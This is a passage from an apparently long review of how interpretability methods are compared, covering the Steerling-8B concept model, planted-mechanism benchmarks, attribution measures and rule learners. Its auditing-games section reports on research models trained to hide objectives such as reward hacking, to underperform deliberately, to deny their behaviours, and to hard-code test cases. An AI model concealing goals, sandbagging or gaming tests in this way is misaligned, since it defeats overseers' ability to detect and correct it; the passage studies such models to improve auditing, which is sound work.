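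The results support the claim that the module doesn't harm performance more as models grow, at least over the range tested. The fitted curves fall more steeply with the module, but this doesn't show that it makes models improve faster. The list of concepts stays the same length at every size, so the module makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters and 4% of Steerling-8B's. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, this handicaps the smallest concept models and exaggerates the improvement as they grow.

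The paper compares Steerling-8B itself with other organisations' models. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B, 60.0% for LLaMA3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Those models were trained with more computing power and on different data, so the gaps are weak evidence of how much the concepts reduce performance.

Madsen and colleagues fit curves for the four interpretability measures only to models with the module, leaving out their ordinary twins, and conclude that models become easier to understand as they grow. All four measures do improve with computing power, but ordinary models might improve too if larger networks generally represent concepts more clearly. Probes on the ordinary twins could show whether the trend comes from the module or from size. Part of the improvement may also come from fitting the same 33,732 concepts into a longer hidden state,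 which has 320 numbers in the smallest model and 4,096 in Steerling-8B.

The predictions for Steerling-8B are also less reassuring than the paper suggests. Its independence loss was 1.55, much worse than the 0.62 predicted by a curve that treats model size and amount of data separately. A curve based on computing power alone predicted 2.16, but it fits the small models less well. Instruction tuning, which teaches the model to answer requests, then raised the loss to 2.86.

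Ismail and colleagues had used some different measures, one of which came close to the missing comparison. They trained probes on the concept part of the hidden state and on the rest of it, and the concept part gave better detection. This result was close to guaranteed, because training had pushed the labelled information into the concept part and out of the rest. Running the same probes on an ordinary twin would have been a real test.

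### Concept names, discovered concepts and steering

The paper's human study tests the names of the concepts, not the model. For 100 concepts, nine annotators saw the words that were unusually common in passages labelled with each one, and wrote their own names for the concepts. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases. Annotators then rated different names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the human ones 3.50, while names taken from similar but different concepts got 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the labels mean something to people. But the words came from the training text, so the results don't depend on anything Steerling learned.

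Guide Labs compared Steerling's discovered concepts with a very weak baseline. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) shows the words that these concepts promote, such as British spellings or forms of "you" in six languages, next to the words promoted by random neuron directions in three other models. The words from the random directions look like nonsense. Researchers trying to understand an ordinary model would normally examine SAE latents instead, but the post criticises SAEs without including any in the comparison.

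Steering makes methods easier to compare because the test needs only a model's text. Nguyen (2026) argues in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that probes and SAEs "steer fragile artifacts", but compares steered Steerling only with unsteered Steerling. The August paper adds prompting to the comparison, using 72 concepts. A language model rated how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well it read, both from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

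| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before mid-training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expresses the concept more strongly than prompting but produces worse text. Its combined score matches prompting's only after mid-training, and the prompting score comes from the earlier model. The prompt was also basic, with the concept's name and description placed before the text, and the model had not yet learned to follow instructions.

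Before mid-training, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team injected them. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of such injections in training. The exact sum at the output layer couldn't prevent it, because their steering method also changes earlier layers, where the sum doesn't apply. The team then used mid-training to train the model on the same kind of injection that the test uses. This is sensible preparation, but it gives the model an advantage over any method without it. Madsen and colleagues say that this kind of steering isn't possible in other existing models, although AxBench had tested it on ordinary ones. They adapt AxBench's test but leave out the methods it compared, such as difference of means. AxBench's published scores can't be used for that comparison, because they combine three ratings and the Steerling-8B scores combine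 two.

Adebayo also reports that suppressing concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80% to 29%, a larger effect than finetuning on 10,000 labelled examples. That would be an impressive improvement over a real alternative, but the comparison doesn't include steering an ordinary model with a probe or SAE. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining*, a post on auditing and controlling the model, leaves the full evaluation to later work.

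### Probes and SAEs on the ordinary twin

The scaling study already contains most of what a fair comparison needs. Researchers could take one pair of models, freeze the ordinary one, and fit linear probes to its last hidden state, using the same concept labels, training passages and rule for combining tokens. They could also train an SAE on that hidden state with about 135,000 latents, at most 160 of them active, to match the size of the concept module.

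All the methods could then be tested on the same held-out passages. AUC would measure how well the probes and the concept module detect each labelled concept. For the SAE, a few labelled examples per concept could be used to select the best latent, as in AxBench. Concept contribution also works for an SAE if one treats its reconstruction as the concept part and its error as the residual. The alignment judge could rate the words promoted by a probe's weights or an SAE's dictionary entry, since either vector can be multiplied by the output weights. Only independence loss would have to be dropped.

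Running the probes and the SAE on the concept twin as well would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. A probe fitted to the twin could probably match the built-in detector, as in Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray experiment, so any advantage in detection would come from how training shaped the model.

The team could check the contribution score with a random control, by training another concept model with the labels shuffled among passages. The named concepts would then lose their meaning, but the contribution might stay high because the discovered concepts could still absorb much of the hidden state. A large drop would be the first evidence that the score depends on the labels.

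The number of labels makes all this time-consuming, but a smaller version could use earlier concept-bottleneck language models, which had far fewer concepts. Madsen and colleagues describe work by Sun and colleagues in 2025 that used ChatGPT to define concepts for single tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. With so few concepts, fitting probes to an ordinary twin would take little time.

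Outsiders can already do part of the work because Guide Labs has released Steerling's weights. Morishige describes running the model locally in *Can You See What's Inside?*. No independent group seems to have published a test of the interpretability claims yet.

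## Procedures for a fair comparison

An outside test of Steerling-8B would need a standard that Guide Labs did not design. Researchers have built several such standards for other methods by planting a mechanism in a model and checking whether a method finds it, hiding a behaviour and letting auditors search for it, scoring the same explanations on many measures, or learning the same kind of simple model in two different ways.

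### Transformers with a planted mechanism

Nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary language model, so Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, start from a known one instead. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x", so for "xacx" the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler works as follows:

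1. It draws the program as a graph of operations and lists the values that each variable can take.
2. It turns every operation on a single position into an MLP layer, and every operation that combines positions into an attention head.
3. It arranges these pieces so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
4. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and writes out the weights.

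In this example, one MLP layer marks every "x" with a 1 and one attention head averages the marks. A method that finds circuits should return those two components and the connection between them.

In compiled models, unlike trained ones, most weights are zero and no two variables share a direction. This suits methods that read single neurons, but it gives an SAE no overlapping variables to separate. Lindner and colleagues, who call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar", tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the variables into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting program still sorted almost perfectly, but it stored each item's target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for every position, so the original program no longer described the model exactly.

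In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train their transformers instead. They assign each step of a program to particular attention heads and MLP layers, then train with three losses. The first rewards correct answers. The second, like the swap between Tokyo and Paris in RAVEL, replaces a step's value with its value on another input, in both the program and the transformer, and penalises any difference between their outputs. The third makes the same kind of swap in components that have no assigned step and penalises any change in the output. Without this third loss, the unassigned components performed part of the computation. In one model that the researchers examined closely, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained transformer.

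Gupta and colleagues compared five ways of finding circuits on 16 of InterpBench's 86 models. ACDC tests connections by intervening on them and discards those with little effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients, and EAP-IG averages gradients over several steps. The other two methods are versions of subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over either nodes or connections. They scored each method by how well it distinguished the planted connections from the rest, measured by AUC.

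| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.54 | 0.03 |

The middle column gives the chance that a randomly drawn ACDC score beats a randomly drawn score of the other method, so 0.5 means no difference. Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is substantially better than both kinds of subnetwork probing. That is too strong for the edge version, because its 0.54 is below their threshold for a small effect.

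The planted form may also suit ACDC. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained them to near perfection, and suspect that this hurt EAP and subnetwork probing. However, EAP-IG also uses gradients and did well. ACDC finds circuits by intervening on activations, which is also how the models learned to confine their computation to the circuit. Results also depend heavily on the kind of intervention. In one model, swapping a component outside the circuit had no effect on the output, but for half of these components, setting the component to zero changed the output at least 75% of the time. A method that sets components to zero would report these and lose points, even though the model does depend on them in that sense.

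Mueller and colleagues tested circuit-finding methods on a model with a planted circuit and on ordinary models, and the methods ranked differently. On the planted model, EAP did slightly better when it replaced activations with averages (an AUC of 0.78) than with activations from other inputs (0.73). On GPT-2, averages did far worse, with an error of 0.29 against 0.03. Measuring each connection's effect exactly, without a gradient shortcut, gave the best result on GPT-2 but an AUC of only 0.28 on the planted model, where random scores got 0.44. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for this slow method. The measures also differ, because only the planted model has known connections to recover, so differences between the models may not fully explain the reversals.

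Planted models allow every method to be judged against the same correct answer, but so far only for some questions. Gupta and colleagues left out SAEs because each model performs a single task and has too few features for a meaningful test. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that such benchmarks check whether a method locates a circuit, not whether it explains what the circuit's parts do, and builds a test of explanations on top of InterpBench.

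### Auditing games

In an auditing game, experimenters train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to identify it. All the auditors examine the same model and answer the same question, so we can compare using an SAE with simply talking to the model, even though the two methods' outputs have nothing in common.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and they had also trained it to conceal this. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which Marks also worked on. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.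 But human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat a game once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 to guess models' hidden behaviours. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing it, and then trained the model not to confess, again in two ways, which produced 56 models. The agent could always chat with the model, usually had one extra tool, and had to submit ten guesses about the behaviour. It ran 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

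With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of games. The best tool, which had the model continue raw text outside any conversation, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. A steering vector meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models reported faults they didn't have.

The winning tool, text continuation, was given many varied prompts written by a second language model. Without them, it did no better than chat. The SAE tool showed the agent latents from 50 generic prompts, filtered by a language model to remove noise. The gap between 58.0% and the SAE's score is therefore partly due to better prompts, and running the SAE on the same prompts would show how much.

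The results also depended on how the models had been trained. Text continuation with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of games on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Continuing raw text resembles what those models did in training. On models that had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark with only the first type of model would have made several tools look far more useful than they are on the second.

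SAEs had one clear success, on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 games with chat alone and in 8 with an SAE. But it succeeded in 14 games with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools that had a helper. Sheshadri and colleagues had also developed their tools using this model and 11 others, so the result may not carry over to models they had not used.

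The score measures the agent as well as the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test cases. The SAE surfaced latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Someone choosing a tool for this agent should count that as a failure, but it isn't evidence that the SAE lacked the information, and a better investigator might have used it.

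All these tools are external. To include a built-in method, experimenters could train the same behaviour into a concept model and its ordinary counterpart, then give the auditors of each model the same budget. They would also have to check that the behaviour is equally strong in both models. Otherwise, the result would depend on which model's behaviour was easier to find.

### How far rankings depend on the measure

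Most comparisons of attribution maps still rely on measures of faithfulness, and often on just one or two. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called LATEC to test how much the choice of measure matters. It scores 17 methods on 20 measures, of which 11 are meant to capture faithfulness, 6 robustness and 3 simplicity. With several networks and datasets of photographs, medical scans and 3D shapes, this makes 7,560 combinations. The table shows how four of the methods ranked on images, from 1 (best) to 17 (worst).

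| | Pixel flipping | Region perturbation | Insertion | Deletion | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP attention | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| LRP | 14 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

LRP attention adapts LRP to transformers, and Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many starting images. Pixel flipping, region perturbation and deletion remove the parts of an image that a map ranks highest and record how the output changes. Insertion adds those parts to an image that starts without them. Sufficiency checks whether images with similar explanations get the same prediction. All five count as measures of faithfulness, but someone who reported only sufficiency would rank LRP first and LRP attention last, while pixel flipping nearly reverses that order.

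Klein and colleagues recommend ranking explanation methods on each of many measures and reporting the spread of ranks along with the average. This makes it harder to make a method look best by choosing a favorable measure. For four methods, including input times gradient, the measures agreed more closely than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases. Ranking methods this way also identified Expected Gradients, which did consistently well on faithfulness and robustness but appeared in none of the 18 earlier studies they reviewed.

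But an average treats the measures as independent, and several of them remove pixels in much the same way. Measures can also agree because they share a flaw. The three simplicity measures gave almost identical rankings, with LRP first and Grad-CAM in the bottom half, although Grad-CAM's maps look more compact to a person. Klein and colleagues suspect this happened because the measures treat each pixel separately, so they count a single solid patch as many important pixels.

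LATEC doesn't remove differences between models either. LRP attention works only on transformers, while the results for most other methods also include convolutional networks, so some of LRP attention's high and low ranks may come from the transformers. Because all 17 methods are external, the benchmark can't rank them against built-in explanations.

Measures of circuits have similar problems. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size using a standard faithfulness score and a behaviour test. The faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. The behaviour test measured how well the circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts, which in most tasks meant giving the same answers. Among circuits found by four common methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score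 did worse on the behaviour test in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

Both scores filled the removed connections with activations from other prompts. When Geng and colleagues computed faithfulness with zeros instead, the two scores often disagreed far more. On an InterpBench model that swaps neighbouring numbers, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 1.2% to 70.1% among circuits made by editing the planted one. This is strong evidence that the type of ablation can change how circuits rank, but weaker evidence that zeros are the wrong choice, because the behaviour test always used activations from other prompts and so had more in common with faithfulness computed the same way.

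### Rules learned directly or copied from a black box

Measures are easier to compare when both explanations have the same form. *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations* (Mahya and Fürnkranz, 2023) uses two algorithms that produce lists of if-then rules. JRip learns its rules directly from the data. GLocalX builds its rules by merging explanations of a black box's individual predictions. The black box in this study was a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

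The usual measure for such copies is fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the black box give the same prediction. If JRip's rules are themselves the model in use, their fidelity is 100% by definition, because they always agree with themselves. GLocalX has to reproduce the predictions of a different model, so its fidelity is a real test. Putting the two figures side by side would compare a definition with a measurement. Mahya and Fürnkranz avoided this by measuring how well both sets of rules matched the forest, which JRip had never seen. The results are percentages:

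| Dataset | JRip, fidelity to forest | GLocalX, fidelity to forest | JRip, accuracy | GLocalX, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 95.7 | 94.2 | 83.9 | 76.2 |
| German (credit risk) | 80.9 | 76.4 | 71.2 | 70.0 |
| NHANES I (mortality) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 78.8 |
| COMPAS (re-arrest) | 83.6 | 80.4 | 78.2 | 75.6 |

JRip matched the forest better on all four datasets. Both had learned from the same kind of data, so they often gave the same answer independently.

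The comparison wasn't equal. JRip learned from 80% of the data, including the 60% that had trained the forest, while GLocalX had only the other 20%. JRip also used 28 rules on the income data while GLocalX used 10, although a GLocalX version with 26 rules did no better. A cleaner design would run a single rule learner twice on the same examples, once with the true labels and once with the forest's predictions as labels. The difference in fidelity would show how much access to the black box helps.

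The income figures also support Rudin's case for simple models in a way the paper doesn't mention. If GLocalX and the forest agree on 94.2% of cases, their accuracies can differ by at most 5.8 points, so the forest was at most 82.0% accurate, while JRip reached 83.9%. If all these figures come from the same test set, JRip's simple rules were more accurate than the black box, and there was little reason to use the forest.

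On the income data, the JRip rules shown in the paper all begin with whether a person is married, while the GLocalX rules use age, working hours and capital gains. The two lists match the forest's predictions about equally well, but they can't both describe how it makes them.

Mahya and Fürnkranz also compared GA2M, which adds up separate curves for features and pairs of features, with MAPLE, which fits a separate linear explanation to each case. They report that GA2M had higher accuracy and fidelity on every dataset, but their table shows two exceptions: MAPLE had higher fidelity on the bank marketing data and higher accuracy on the credit card fraud data. For the comparison, they reduced each method to one fixed weight per feature. This removed GA2M's curves and MAPLE's separate explanations, so the scores don't measure either method as people would use it. FunnyBirds had the same difficulty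 converting boxes and heat maps into a common form.

### Matching remedies to sources of advantage

Each of the six sources of home-field advantage has at least one remedy that researchers have already used.

| Source of advantage | Remedy | Case that used it | What may stay unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each method explains a different model | Run external methods on both models | B-cos classifiers in the grid game | The measure can still suit one method |
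| The measure matches one side's training | Use a measure neither side trained on | Predicted bracket errors in sparse transformers | A model's design can suit the test without training |
| Researchers assume faithfulness from the design | Add random controls | Random subgraphs for graph networks; frozen SAEs | A crude measure can miss real differences |
| One side supplies the concepts or labels | Take concepts from a third party | Stack Exchange tags for SAE steering | Researchers still choose which concepts to keep |
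| The opponent is weak | Tune opponents equally | The "quiver of arrows" for SAE probes | Equal numbers of trials favour methods with few settings |
| Accuracy, computing power or data differ | Match accuracy and cost | Sparse attention at nearly equal loss; the finetuned dense control | Matching one can unbalance another |

Some of these remedies conflict. Gao and colleagues matched their sparse and dense transformers on prediction loss but not on computing power. With equal computing power, the dense model's circuits might be larger because the model would do more. One pair of models can't settle this, but researchers can train several of each kind and plot explanation scores against accuracy, labeling each point with the computing power used.

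Taking concepts from a third party makes it harder to test a built-in method on its own model, because a concept bottleneck has units only for the concepts on its list, whereas a probe can learn any concept that has labels. Leaving out the missing concepts favours the bottleneck, but counting them as failures makes the test measure the length of the list. When the model already exists, as with Steerling-8B, it is best to report coverage separately and compare detection only on the concepts that both methods can express.

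Preparing models properly for an evaluation can conflict with using a neutral measure, meaning one that neither side has trained on. When Hesse and colleagues trained every network on incomplete images, the scores became more meaningful, but the test then used the kind of images the networks had trained on. Similarly, a measure used to tune both sides is no longer neutral, so researchers can tune on one measure and report another.

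Random controls are hard to match on accuracy. The SAE with a frozen decoder, for instance, reconstructed activations much less accurately than the trained one. Giving the control more latents might close that gap, but would also make it more likely that one of them fits a concept by chance. A comparison at equal size measures everything that training adds, while one at equal reconstruction leaves out the improvement in reconstruction and so comes closer to testing whether the latents mean anything.
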